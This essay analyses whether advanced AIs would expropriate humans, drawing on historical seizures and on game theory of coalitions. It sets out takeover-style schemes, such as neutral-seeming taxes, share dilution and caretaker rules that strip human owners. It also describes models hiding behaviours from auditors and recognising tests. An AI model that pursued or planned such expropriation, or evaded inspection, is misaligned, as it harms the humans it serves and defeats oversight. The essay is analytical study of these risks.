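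Blurring works by making some AIs unsure which side they would be on. Suppose five of the ten AIs own firms jointly with humans, manage money for human clients, or began as digital copies of human brains (Filan said in the AXRP interview that he would count such copies as human). If all five refuse to join a robbery, the other five are one short of a majority.

But the organiser can choose where to draw the line. It could promise to spare every doubtful case and take only from biological humans who do no work and hold property in their own names, which would leave the five AIs in the middle with much less to fear. So mixed organisations may protect the people inside them better than they protect a pensioner with a house and some shares. They may also not last, because firms would stop hiring humans if human workers became useless. Human and AI property would then be easier to tell apart just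 as humans became easier to rob.

Assadi doubts that AIs would draw the line between AIs and humans. Most ways of dividing the world, including most natural ones, have not led to war, and those that did rarely led to wars of extermination. He sees no reason to expect all AIs to unite against all humans rather than form mixed coalitions or, once humans matter less, AI-only coalitions. He makes an exception for a world where humans deny AIs any rights. AIs would then share a grievance against humans, and he notes that slave revolts have historically led to massacres of free people in general.

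The rarity of wars gives less reason to expect AIs to respect human property than to expect them to spare human lives. Rival countries often leave each other alone because fighting is destructive, but AIs might be able to take human property without fighting.

### Amazon and the ants

Filan suggested in the AXRP interview that advanced AIs might see humans roughly as humans see animals. The AIs could organise their economy in ways humans couldn't understand, much as ants can't understand a joint-stock company, and leave humans out of it. Assadi answered that a man selling ice cream on a beach might not understand Amazon's corporate structure even after ten years of teaching, but Amazon doesn't expropriate him. He takes part in the economy at the level he understands. Assadi added the condition that both sides started out in the same property system.

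Amazon would gain almost nothing from taking the man's cart, and courts and police stronger than Amazon would punish the theft. The example shows that a very large gap in sophistication need not lead to robbery when somebody stronger enforces the law, but it is poor evidence about a world in which the sophisticated parties are the enforcers.

The shared property system is a stronger part of the reply, because all the AIs that relied on its rules would see any change to them. But a single legal system can still treat groups differently. The women in Hume's example lived in the same societies as the men who denied them property. Sharing a system with humans could even give AIs a motive to deny humans property. Assadi suggests, as a possible compromise, that a company might own part of each AI it builds and so receive some of its wages. AIs would then pay human shareholders every year, and a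 rule cancelling human claims would increase the income of them all.

People who doubt that AIs would deal with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this is because we can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it, even though their work would be useful. Ants could clean pipes, chase away other insects or look for leaks inside walls. A million of them eat about 3 dollars' worth of sugar a day, and she guesses that for 5 dollars they could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean, while a human cleaner costs about 35 dollars an hour. AIs can talk to humans, so they won't have this communication problem.

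Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. Even then, she thinks a weak creature that can talk could agree to move out of the way instead of being killed. In her example, people offer ants a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the house, which is better for both sides than fighting. But the ants would lose the house, and a human who accepted such an offer for her land would keep her life but still have her land taken. Communication therefore seems to protect lives better than it protects property.

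Filan also thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every major way of coordinating. AIs might discover something as far beyond language as language is beyond what ants do. Assadi replied that AIs able to make one such leap should expect later AIs to make another, so a rule that protected only the best coordinators would eventually endanger most AIs. He added that there may be no more leaps, and Filan pointed out that they would run out at some point. Until they do, Assadi's reply is a good argument against basing protection on skill in coordination. It doesn't work against a rule that protects only AIs, because AIs that fell behind would still be protected.

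### Why don't people spare pigs?

Filan pressed the comparison with animals, arguing that pigs may not understand ownership but in some sense understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that this case lacks reciprocity because animals kill one another and sometimes kill people, so people who kill animals aren't breaking a shared rule. He accepted that his argument would be much weaker if humans went around killing AIs.

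Filan answered that the precedent argument needs a different kind of reciprocity, in which AIs spare humans for fear of what stronger AIs will do to them. By the same reasoning, people should spare pigs for fear of what AIs will do to people, and they don't. Assadi gave two differences between the cases. People want to eat pigs in particular, whereas an AI that wanted matter could find nearly all of it outside human bodies. Also, most people have never considered that AIs might one day treat them as they treat animals, while AIs will certainly know that other AIs will come later. He said that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian.

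The remark about bodies shouldn't reassure property owners, because everything they own is matter outside human bodies. The other difference can be checked roughly, since some people expect powerful AIs soon. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general population, but most of them still eat meat. This suggests that people can understand a precedent and ignore it. It isn't strong evidence, because one person's diet has almost no effect on how AIs will behave, whereas ten AIs that emptied every human bank account would set a very visible example.

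Reciprocity might still help humans because, unlike pigs, they can keep contracts with AIs and respect AIs' property. A rule protecting everyone who respects others' property would therefore cover them. But AIs would have to prefer this rule to one that covered only AIs, and fear alone gives them little reason to do so unless they expect the narrower rule to break down.

### Rules that never mention humans

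AIs might not need a law that treats them differently from humans, because a law can be worded to apply to everyone and still take property only from those who can't meet its terms. The economics blog Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3542* (2021) reproduces a passage in which Hume says that property laws are general and ignore an owner's character and situation. He says they will take everything from a generous man who acquired it by mistake and give it to a miser who already has far too much. This generality protects humans as long as courts look only at whose name is on the deed, but it also means that a court would enforce a general tax on a family that couldn't pay it.

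In an online exchange in 2026, a sceptic asked what would happen if AIs were followers of Henry George, the economist who wanted governments to tax the value of land. The sceptic's flat could hold several hundred racks of servers, so the tax on it might be far more than a human could afford. The sceptic added that AIs could even tax atoms, and that the carbon in a human body does nothing for an AI economy. A defender of strong property rights replied that people could own gold or index funds, which hold shares in many companies. These should gain value as the economy grows, even if their owners produce nothing.

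The harm from the tax would depend on its size. Suppose an AI could earn 100 a year from the land under a family's house. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it would pay up to 2,000 for the land. A tax of 10 a year lowers this to 1,800, so a family that can't pay the tax can sell and move somewhere cheaper with most of its wealth. A tax of 90 a year lowers it to 200, so the family has to move after losing nine tenths of the value of its land.

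The sceptic agreed that index funds would work if the rules stayed the same, but expected the rules to change. There would be 8 billion useless humans and 8 trillion AIs doing all the work, so if every AI could vote, humans would have about 0.1 percent of the vote. The AIs could then vote to raise taxes until humans died out. The defender answered that others could later do the same to the AIs who had voted for it, and that a group does not always do something just because it would gain.

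A land tax hurts some AIs. Suppose humans own 30 percent of the land and three AIs own 50, 15 and 5 percent. If a tax raises 100 in proportion to land and the AIs share the money equally, the AI with the most land pays 50 and gets back about 33.

| Owner | Pays | Receives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| AI with 50% of the land | 50 | 33 | −17 |
| AI with 15% of the land | 15 | 33 | +18 |
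| AI with 5% of the land | 5 | 33 | +28 |

The biggest landowner among the three AIs has the same reason as the humans to oppose the tax, even if it has no sympathy for them and no fear of setting a precedent. But it would lose the vote two to one, so it might propose seizing only the humans' land instead. All three AIs would gain if they split that land equally. So AIs that own a lot of property are good allies for humans against taxes that apply to all owners, but not against seizures that target only humans.

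The defender claimed more generally that strong property rights are stable among many players when shifts of power are uncertain and the players are either cautious or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. On this view, the real contest is between order and chaos, and AIs and humans are both on the side of order. The sceptic asked how cautious the AIs would have to be and how large the gains, and doubted that AIs would be very specialised. If they all had much the same skills, they would gain less from trading with one another and so lose less if trade became harder. The defender also pointed out that Americans leave the Amish alone, but the Amish work for a living, and most other Americans probably feel some goodwill towards them.

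Some taxes would fall almost entirely on humans. Mowshowitz noticed this in proposals by the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested paying for redistribution by taxing health care or homes in good locations. AIs would not pay these taxes because they don't get ill or want homes with good views. A heavy tax on food would work the same way.

Another participant in the exchange raised a weakness specific to shares, which is that companies can dilute them by issuing new ones. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and has 100 shares, 40 owned by humans and 60 by AIs. If it sells the AIs 900 new shares at the fair price of 10 each, it becomes worth 10,000, and the humans' shares are still worth 400, although they now make up only 4 percent of the total. If it sells the new shares for 1 each, it becomes worth 1,900, and the humans' shares are worth only 76. The AIs gain 324 at the humans' expense without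 anyone cancelling a share, and they could approve the sale because they hold most of the votes.

The blog art with code describes a rule based on competence. It would be hard to pass a law allowing only AIs to own things, but courts already appoint caretakers for people who can't manage their own affairs. If AIs decided that humans fell below the required standard, every human would need an AI caretaker to control their assets. The humans would remain the owners on paper, and their comfort would depend on the caretakers.

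*on owning galaxies*, a LessWrong post, suggests that an advanced AI might not need a new rule to take human property, because it could persuade people to sign it away in contracts that courts would enforce. The post also raises the objection about dividing lines, arguing that many AIs might agree to uphold one another's property without including humans. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in the comments that money might keep its value if developers succeeded in making AIs follow their written specifications, which tell them to serve users and obey the law. This protection relies on training rather than fear of precedent, and it would work better against robbery than against neutral rules, since an AI trained to obey the law would presumably collect a tax that had passed by a lawful vote.

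| Rule | AIs that would also lose |
|---|---|
| Only AIs may own property | None |
| Heavy taxes on food and medicine | Almost none |
| Heavy tax on land | AIs that own a lot of land |
| Cheap new shares for chosen buyers | Other small shareholders |
| Caretakers for owners who fail a test | Older or simpler AIs |
| Courts enforce any signed contract | AIs that cleverer ones could trick |

The rules lower in the table are safer for humans because they would also threaten some AIs, which would have a reason to vote against them or demand exemptions. Any AI would see that a tax on food was meant to hurt humans, so the tax would set much the same precedent as openly seizing human property. Its neutral wording would matter mainly while human voters and judges still had to approve it, or if training had made AIs unwilling to break the law but willing to change it.

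The defender in the online exchange hoped that a gradual, peaceful transition would make it hard for AIs to decide where to draw the line. The defender also suggested writing the rules into unalterable software that controlled the robots and computers. This would block hostile votes, including neutrally worded ones, unless an AI found a way around the software. But humans would have to get it installed while they still had enough power to insist, and they would have to foresee which taxes and share sales it needed to forbid.

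## What happened when strong groups took from weak ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could rob humans without making any other owner nervous, while Assadi thinks the robbery would frighten them all. People have taken property from weaker groups many times, and those cases give us some evidence on the question. If the precedent argument is right, other owners should have felt less secure after a seizure and worked, saved or invested less. If the reputation argument is right, onlookers should have become less willing to lend to the taker or invest with it.

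### War Communism

Economic historians agree with Assadi that output collapsed under War Communism. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) used records of harvests and about sixty industrial products to estimate Russia's national income for each year from 1913 to 1928. By 1921, income within the same borders was more than three fifths below its 1913 level. They rank this collapse as Russia's worst economic disaster of the twentieth century.

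The Bolsheviks didn't cause all of the fall in income. Income had already dropped by nearly a fifth by 1917, the year they took power, and that drop was roughly 30 percent of the total. A civil war followed, which can do enormous damage by itself. Markevich and Harrison note that production in the Confederacy fell by half during the American Civil War.

They nevertheless blame confiscation more than the fighting. Output fell fastest before the fighting peaked in 1919, and the fall was concentrated in the sectors that the government nationalised. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, although that year has the poorest records. Farmers had no reason to grow more than they needed, because the government took the surplus. Three bad harvests, partly caused by war and weather, ended in the famine of 1921. Recovery began in 1922, after the government allowed private trade again.

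This is good evidence that people produce less when a government takes what they produce, but weak evidence about AIs that took only from idle humans, because the figures don't separate the effect of onlookers' fear from the effect of victims' losses.

But the Soviet case does show how a seizure can spread. In June 1918 the government nationalised large-scale industry. By November 1920 it had extended the policy to workshops with more than five workers if they used engines, or more than ten if they didn't. The owner of a small sawmill would have been right to worry in 1918, because size is a matter of degree and the government could lower the threshold.

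### Cherokee removal

The United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s, although it had promised in treaties to protect it. By the 1820s many Cherokees farmed much as their white neighbours did, and the nation had a written constitution and a newspaper. Georgia claimed the land anyway and gave it to white citizens by lottery. In 1835 John Ross, the Cherokees' principal chief, came home to find a lottery winner's household living in his house.

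The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but neither the state nor President Andrew Jackson acted on the ruling. A small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the land for 5 million dollars, and the Senate approved it by one vote over the protests of most Cherokees. In 1838 soldiers forced out about 16,000 people, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

White landowners do not seem to have taken the seizure of Indian land as a threat to their own. Americans bought about 20 million acres of federal land in 1836, roughly ten times as much as in 1830, and much of it had recently belonged to Indian nations. Easy credit drove a good part of this boom, so the sales reflect more than confidence in property rights. Still, buyers who feared losing their land would hardly have put so much money into it. Georgia had also barred Cherokees from testifying in court against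 whites, which made white owners' titles to former Cherokee land safer.

Other Indian nations had much more to fear, because the precedent set by the Cherokees' treatment applied to them. In the same decade the government removed the Choctaws, Creeks, Chickasaws and Seminoles. It promised the removed nations permanent homes in the West, but later broke up most of that land too. Between 1887 and 1934, Indian landholdings across the country fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

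The case also weakens Assadi's hope that a shared system of property would protect humans. The Cherokees had adopted their neighbours' farming methods, written laws those neighbours could read, and won in the neighbours' highest court, but they were still easy to single out.

### Did removal make later wars costlier?

Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes could no longer take American offers seriously, which worsened the costly wars that followed. In the AXRP interview he makes the stronger claim that tribes further west would no longer do business with the United States and would fight to the death.

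The Cherokees' forced march in 1838 did not stop other Indian nations from making treaties with the United States. The Lakota, Cheyenne, Crow and several others signed one at Fort Laramie in 1851, and the government went on making treaties with Indian nations until Congress ended the practice in 1871. These nations may not have trusted the United States, but they could not move out of its reach, and refusing to negotiate could leave them worse off.

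The milder version is harder to judge. The Seminoles fought removal from 1835 to 1842. The war killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost at least $30 million, six times the price in the Cherokee treaty. But the Seminoles were resisting their own removal, and the war began before the Cherokees had left. In 1837 an American general seized the Seminole leader Osceola, who had come to talk under a flag of truce. In 1864 Colorado troops killed well over a hundred Cheyennes and Arapahos at Sand Creek, where they had camped believing the army would protect them, and war spread across the plains.

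These cases support Assadi's point that broken promises can make the next enemy fight harder. They don't show that Cherokee removal caused the later wars, because the nations that fought had more recent grievances of their own.

Assadi blames removal partly on Jackson's racism and partly on the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. The settlers gained the land, while soldiers fought the wars and taxpayers funded them. People who bear only a small part of the losses from taking have little reason to hold back, even if the taking leaves their side as a whole worse off.

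In the interview, Filan raised the related worry that each AI might have a small chance of taking something, say 0.5 percent, and that once one had done it, the others would have less reason not to. If a hundred such AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would take something is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Assadi answered that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to police Jackson.

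The policy that Assadi thinks would have been rational would also have been bad for owners. Thomas Jefferson wanted the Indian nations to take up modern farming, which Assadi says might have left them needing only a tenth of their land. The United States would then have obtained the rest through partly forced sales. Assadi calls this economically rational, though not just. So on his account, self-interest gave the United States a reason to leave the owners some of their land, but not most of it.

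### Conquerors who left owners in place

Assadi also points out that conquest has seldom meant taking everything. After conquering Mexico, the Spanish made members of the Aztec royal family into nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. He tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

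These conquerors spared people who were useful to them. Assadi himself says that sparing people in the Aztec case made Mexico easier to run. The Chinese farmers survived because they could pay taxes from their crops. Neither motive would protect rentiers, who would not help govern or produce anything.

### Tasmania

Assadi thinks the clearest case of a total seizure that benefited the stronger group was the British colonisation of Tasmania, which began in 1803. In his account, the islanders had been cut off for about 12,000 years and had lost much of their technology. The British could not negotiate with the islanders, who had no authorities to speak for them. The British exiled the survivors, who gradually died out. He adds in the interview that one small population descends from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

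He is right about the scale of the disaster. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British arrived. In the war that followed, mostly in the 1820s, they killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed many hundreds of them. By the mid-1830s the government held only about 200 of the survivors, in exile on Flinders Island, where most of them died.

But negotiation was possible. From 1830 the colony's agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled with Aboriginal companions and persuaded the remaining bands to stop fighting. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been prisoners but had freely given up their country to the governor after defending themselves, and that he had not kept his promises. The historian Henry Reynolds has argued that they had made something close to a treaty. If so, the islanders were able to bargain but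 could not make the British keep their promises.

Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out either. Some people today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, and others from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who lived on the main island until her death in 1905. In the 2021 census about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. That number includes people whose ancestors came from elsewhere in Australia, and Tasmanians have long disputed who belongs to the community. The state has returned several areas of land since 1995.

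The seizure does not seem to have made colonists doubt their own land titles. As in America, the next people to lose land resembled the earlier victims. In 1835 John Batman, a Tasmanian settler who had fought in the war, signed an agreement with Aboriginal elders for about 600,000 acres around what is now Melbourne. The governor of New South Wales declared it void, saying the land already belonged to the Crown.

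### Japanese Americans in 1942

In 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, two thirds of them US citizens. Many families had only a few days to sell farms, shops and furniture, and buyers took advantage by offering low prices. Others lost what they left behind to thieves or because the taxes on it went unpaid. The government did not confiscate most of their property outright.

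In 1983 a commission set up by Congress estimated that Japanese Americans forced from the West Coast during the Second World War had lost property worth between 41 and 206 million dollars in 1945 prices, not counting lost earnings. The government had paid about 37 million dollars in compensation under a 1948 law.

Japanese Americans' losses don't appear to have frightened other owners much. The United States was also at war with Germany and Italy, but it detained German and Italian immigrants individually and left the great majority at home. About 85 million Americans bought war bonds, lending their savings to the government that had forced Japanese Americans from their farms and shops. Patriotism and a shortage of things to buy explain many of these purchases, but they still suggest that fear of confiscation wasn't widespread.

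Some onlookers did worry about being mistaken for the victims, and many Chinese Americans wore badges that said they were Chinese. The precedent argument depends on onlookers defending the victim when they fear being next, but they may instead try to distinguish themselves from the victim. An older AI that feared its stronger successors would treat it the way they treated humans might find it easier to stress how it differed from humans than to defend them.

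Hawaii was closer to the fighting than the mainland, and more than a third of its population was of Japanese descent, but the authorities detained fewer than 2,000 of these people. One important reason was that the local economy could not do without their labour. Most kept their homes, while people of the same ancestry on the mainland, whose work was easier to replace, were treated much worse.

Assadi's own example of a line that moved is the pastor Martin Niemöller's poem about failing to speak out when the Nazi regime came for others. Niemöller supported Hitler at first, but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. The regime drew its line by ancestry and he drew his by religion, so it persecuted people he had thought were safe. An AI could make a similar mistake if it expected others to spare digital copies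 of human brains, or firms that AIs own jointly with people.

### Foreign owners and foreign lenders

*Sovereign Theft* (Tomz and Wright 2008) collects cases from 1929 to 2004 in which governments seized foreign-owned businesses or defaulted on loans from private foreign lenders. It counts forced sales and forced changes to contracts as seizures.

Another question is whether cheating one kind of investor spoils a government's relations with the others. Suppose a government would gain 10 by seizing foreign-owned mines and 10 by refusing to repay its foreign loans. If either act would destroy the trust of all investors, which is worth 15, the government loses 5 by doing one and gains 5 by doing both, so it should do both at once or neither. If lenders don't care about mines and mine owners don't care about loans, it can do each whenever that act is profitable.

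Defaults were most common in the 1930s and 1980s, and seizures in the 1970s. This suggests that reputations were narrow, so that a government could seize mining companies' property without alarming banks. Another possible explanation, from Tomz and Wright, is that governments took whatever kind of foreign investment they had most of. Direct investment was a larger part of what developing countries owed foreigners in the 1970s, and loans were a larger part in the 1980s.

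Their list of countries is less reassuring for a lender who ignores seizures.

| | Never seized | Seized at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted | 53 countries | 14 countries |
| Defaulted at some point | 35 countries | 60 countries |

Of the countries that defaulted, 63 percent also seized foreign businesses at some point, compared with 21 percent of those that never defaulted. The difference is far too large to be chance, but poverty or political upheaval could have caused both kinds of taking, and some of the countries had existed for only a few years. It seems that onlookers could have learned something from how a government treated others, but that this did not lead governments to concentrate their defaults and seizures in the same years, as a shared reputation would have encouraged.

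### Who leaves after a broken contract?

Wellhausen (2012), in *When Governments Break Contracts*, measured how investors react to broken contracts. She studied yearly investment from richer countries into emerging economies between 1998 and 2008, across 2,524 pairs of countries. She treated a contract as broken when a foreign investor publicly sued the government before an international tribunal.

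In the year after such a suit, investment from the investor's own country was lower by 28.3 million dollars on average, about a third of the average yearly flow of 83.2 million between two countries. Over a five-year window, the estimated fall was 46.8 million. Investment from other countries did not change significantly. The method explains only one or two percent of the yearly variation within each pair of countries, so the exact sizes are less reliable than the difference between the investor's own country and others.

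In 2009, after a fire in a Russian-owned casino killed nine people, Ukraine's government closed every gambling business in the country. *Nationality and Leverage in a Globalized World*, the opening chapter of Wellhausen's book, reports that almost half of the casinos seemed to be open again a day later, including others with the same Russian owner. An Estonian firm with 24 casinos could not legally reopen and left the country, estimating its losses at about $28 million. The ban applied to everyone on paper, so it resembled the neutrally worded rules that AIs might use against humans. Russian and Ukrainian firms had little reason to protest, because they gained from the Estonians' departure.

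Wellhausen's explanation is that firms from one country share risks. The same treaty protects them, the same diplomats represent them, and the same quarrel between governments can hurt them all, so a broken promise to one is a warning to the others. She also finds that governments break more contracts where foreign investors come from more countries, because each group that leaves is a smaller share of the total. This counts against the hope that variety among AIs would protect humans. Variety makes a robbery harder to organise, but it may make it easier for a taker to offend one group and keep trading with the rest.

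Some of the protection in these cases comes from a powerful government that backs the owners. After Argentina failed for years to pay about 300 million dollars that tribunals had awarded to two American firms, President Obama suspended some of its trade benefits in 2012. Human owners would have no government stronger than the AIs to back them.

Investors may notice even less than Wellhausen's figures suggest. Burzo's *How Political Risk Influences FDI Destinations for MNEs* (2024) found that lawsuits alone don't explain later investment, and that the outcome of the dispute also matters. A settlement may even reassure investors that a government will negotiate with them. Burzo also interviewed 25 lawyers, officials, managers and others involved in investment decisions. More than 70 percent said these disputes were not relevant to multinational firms, and one company lawyer told him, "we have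 never turned down a deal because of ISDS" (suits of this kind).

The sample is small, and firms that ignore lawsuits might still notice an army taking over an oil field. AIs would also find it much easier than a busy executive does to look up how someone has treated others. But for the reputation argument to work, onlookers must also think that a theft they know about bears on their own prospects.

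### Borrowing again after a default

Lenders charge defaulters more, but many seem to forgive quickly. In *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (2009), Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza found that the gap between interest rates on emerging-market bonds and American rates was about 4 percentage points wider in the first year after a default and 2.5 points wider in the second. They found no significant difference after that.

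Averages across defaults hide differences in how much lenders lost. Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch, in *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts* (2013), studied 180 debt restructurings in 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Countries that imposed larger losses paid higher interest rates afterwards and waited longer before they could borrow again. A country that imposed losses about 22 percentage points larger than another's, a typical gap, still paid roughly 1.5 percentage points more in interest four or five years later.

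An AI that took everything humans owned would be at the severe end of this scale, if other AIs counted the theft against it. But lenders who raise rates after a default are reacting to what a country did to lenders, so these studies are better evidence about an AI that cheated its own partners than about one that robbed somebody else.

The broader penalties for default are uncertain. Tomz and Wright cite a finding that countries traded less after defaulting, which might be punishment by creditors, but also later work in which the fall in trade was unrelated to which countries had lent the money. Tomz's own study of three centuries of lending found no evidence that creditors explicitly used trade sanctions to punish defaulters.

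### Russia's frozen reserves

In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia still owns the money but can't use it, so the freeze falls short of expropriation. It is a good test of whether onlookers react, because every central bank holds similar reserves and can choose where to keep them.

Central banks did buy much more gold, which they can store at home, where foreign governments can't freeze it. By the World Gold Council's count, they bought an average of about 470 tonnes a year from 2010 to 2021, more than 1,000 tonnes in each of the next three years, and about 860 in 2025. Fear of a freeze was probably one motive, especially for countries on bad terms with the West. It can't have been the only one, since the largest buyer in 2024 and 2025 was Poland, one of Russia's firmest opponents.

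Central banks did not abandon the dollar, however. According to the International Monetary Fund, its share of the world's foreign exchange reserves fell from about 59 percent at the end of 2021 to about 57 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Part of that decline came from the dollar weakening against other currencies, which lowers its share even when no one sells. A central bank that wanted to leave both the dollar and the euro had few large alternatives apart from gold, and most governments could reassure themselves that their own reserves were safe because they had no plans to invade a neighbour.

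The governments that froze Russia's money also seem to have worried about their credibility. They spent years debating whether to take it outright to help Ukraine. In December 2025 European Union leaders decided to borrow 90 billion euros for Ukraine instead, after Belgium, where most of the money is held, objected to the legal and financial risks. Officials had warned that confiscation could discourage other countries from holding euros.

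### Where insecurity spread

| Case | What marked out the victims | Who else had reason to worry | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Russia | Size of business, surplus grain | Nearly every producer | Produce less, leave the cities |
| Cherokee removal | Ancestry | Other Indian nations | Fight or sign treaties |
| Tasmania | Ancestry | Aboriginal people on the mainland | Fight or sign agreements |
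| Japanese Americans | Ancestry | People mistaken for them | Stress the difference |
| Broken contracts | Nationality | Firms from the same country | Invest elsewhere |
| Frozen reserves | War on a neighbour | Governments on bad terms with the West | Buy gold |

When strong groups seized property from weak ones, insecurity spread furthest where it was unclear who could be targeted, and reached mainly people who resembled the victims where it was clear. In both cases, onlookers wanted to know whether the next seizure could include them.

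Whether a group suffers for taking property depends on what those it frightens can do in response. The Indian nations had as much reason for fear as anyone in the table, but they could hurt the United States only by fighting it. Foreign firms risked far less and could hurt a government by investing elsewhere. AIs that could move their work and savings would be well placed to punish such a group, if they saw the robbery as a threat to themselves.

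The historical record probably makes taking look safer than it is. Takers tend to choose victims with whom few powerful people identify. When a government decides against a seizure because it would alarm other owners, there is usually no event for historians to count. The debate over seizing Russia's reserves is unusual because the governments held much of it in public.

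## Could a coalition of AIs trust one another after taking from humans?

An AI that helps rob humans has reason to fear its accomplices only if they can't make a binding promise not to rob one another. In Grace's example, six of ten AIs take the humans' property, and each then has to worry about the other five. The models of coalitions that turn on their members also assume that nobody can make a binding promise. If the six AIs could make one, they would be richer after the theft and have no more to fear from one another than before it.

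Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs will probably have ways of binding themselves that people lack. Assadi also expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but he doubts they will overcome every difficulty, because some aren't caused by stupidity.

### Why rational parties fail to agree

James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) asks why rational governments ever fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want a group of data centres worth 100. A would win a fight 60 percent of the time, and fighting would use up resources worth 10 on each side. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest.

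Fearon found two main obstacles to such settlements. One is private information, which each side has a reason to misrepresent. If A thinks it would win 90 percent of the time, and B thinks its own chance is 50 percent, A won't accept less than 80 and B won't accept less than 40, which is together more than there is to divide. Similarly, before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence but couldn't use it to change Russian minds, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

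The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which both sides know the facts but one would later gain by breaking the deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. The threat of later retaliation doesn't help them, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed and can't retaliate.

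Changes in strength cause the same problem. Suppose the data centres are worth 1,000 and earn 50 a year, and a fight would cost B 100. A and B are equally strong today, but from next year A would win 80 percent of the time. If B fights now, it can expect to get 500 − 100 = 400. If it waits, A will offer it only what it could get by fighting next year, which is 200 − 100 = 100. Even if A let B have all of this year's income, B would end up with about 145. B therefore attacks now, although both sides understand each other perfectly. AIs could often be in this position, since a single upgrade might change which of them is stronger.

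Dividing the humans' property could upset the balance of power among the AIs. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Data centres would also strengthen whichever AI received them. But Fearon notes that such shifts in power lead to war only if even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes the odds of winning, and AIs could divide chips very finely.

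He also considered indivisible goods, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is another commitment problem, because two claimants could toss a coin for the throne if each trusted the other to accept the result.

### Reading another AI's mind

The most direct way for AIs to overcome private information is to inspect one another. An AI could hand over its weights, and its partner could study them or run a copy through staged situations. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to see whether they would commit fraud. Some writers expect AIs to cooperate without any contact, each predicting the other's behavior. Assadi accepts this when one AI knows another well enough to simulate it.

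Access to a model's weights is not enough to inspect it. Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than like software that can be formally verified. Asking the model is not enough either. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions, claiming among other things to have a hidden objective.

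In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well one AI can investigate another. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs when Haiku could only chat, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool, which used another AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue. Tools that read the model's internal states were less effective. They helped somewhat with the easier models, but often made Haiku's guesses worse when the models had been trained more thoroughly not to confess.

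Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and better tools have appeared since. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models trained to translate another model's internal states into ordinary text. AI investigators with these translations were better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than those without them. The translations also showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. This weakens Assadi's thousand scenarios as a test, because a partner that recognises them as staged can behave well in every one.

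Researchers have become less hopeful about explaining these networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, described its move towards narrower practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now uses translations of internal states to monitor models, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

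An AI choosing accomplices needs to rule out betrayal, which is harder than detecting it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little." Suppose one AI in five would betray its partner after a robbery, and an inspection catches 58 percent of these traitors without ever accusing an honest AI. Of 1,000 AIs, 884 would pass, including 84 traitors, so a partner that passes still has a 9.5 percent chance of being one.

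Whether that is good enough depends on how much the humans own. In the earlier calculation, a 2.5 percent chance that the line between humans and AIs would fail was enough to deter an AI when humans held 2 percent of the combined wealth and failure meant a yearly risk of 20 percent. To make a partner that safe, the inspection would have to catch about 90 percent of traitors. If humans held 20 percent of the wealth, the AI would accept a 25 percent chance of failure, so it would not need an inspection.

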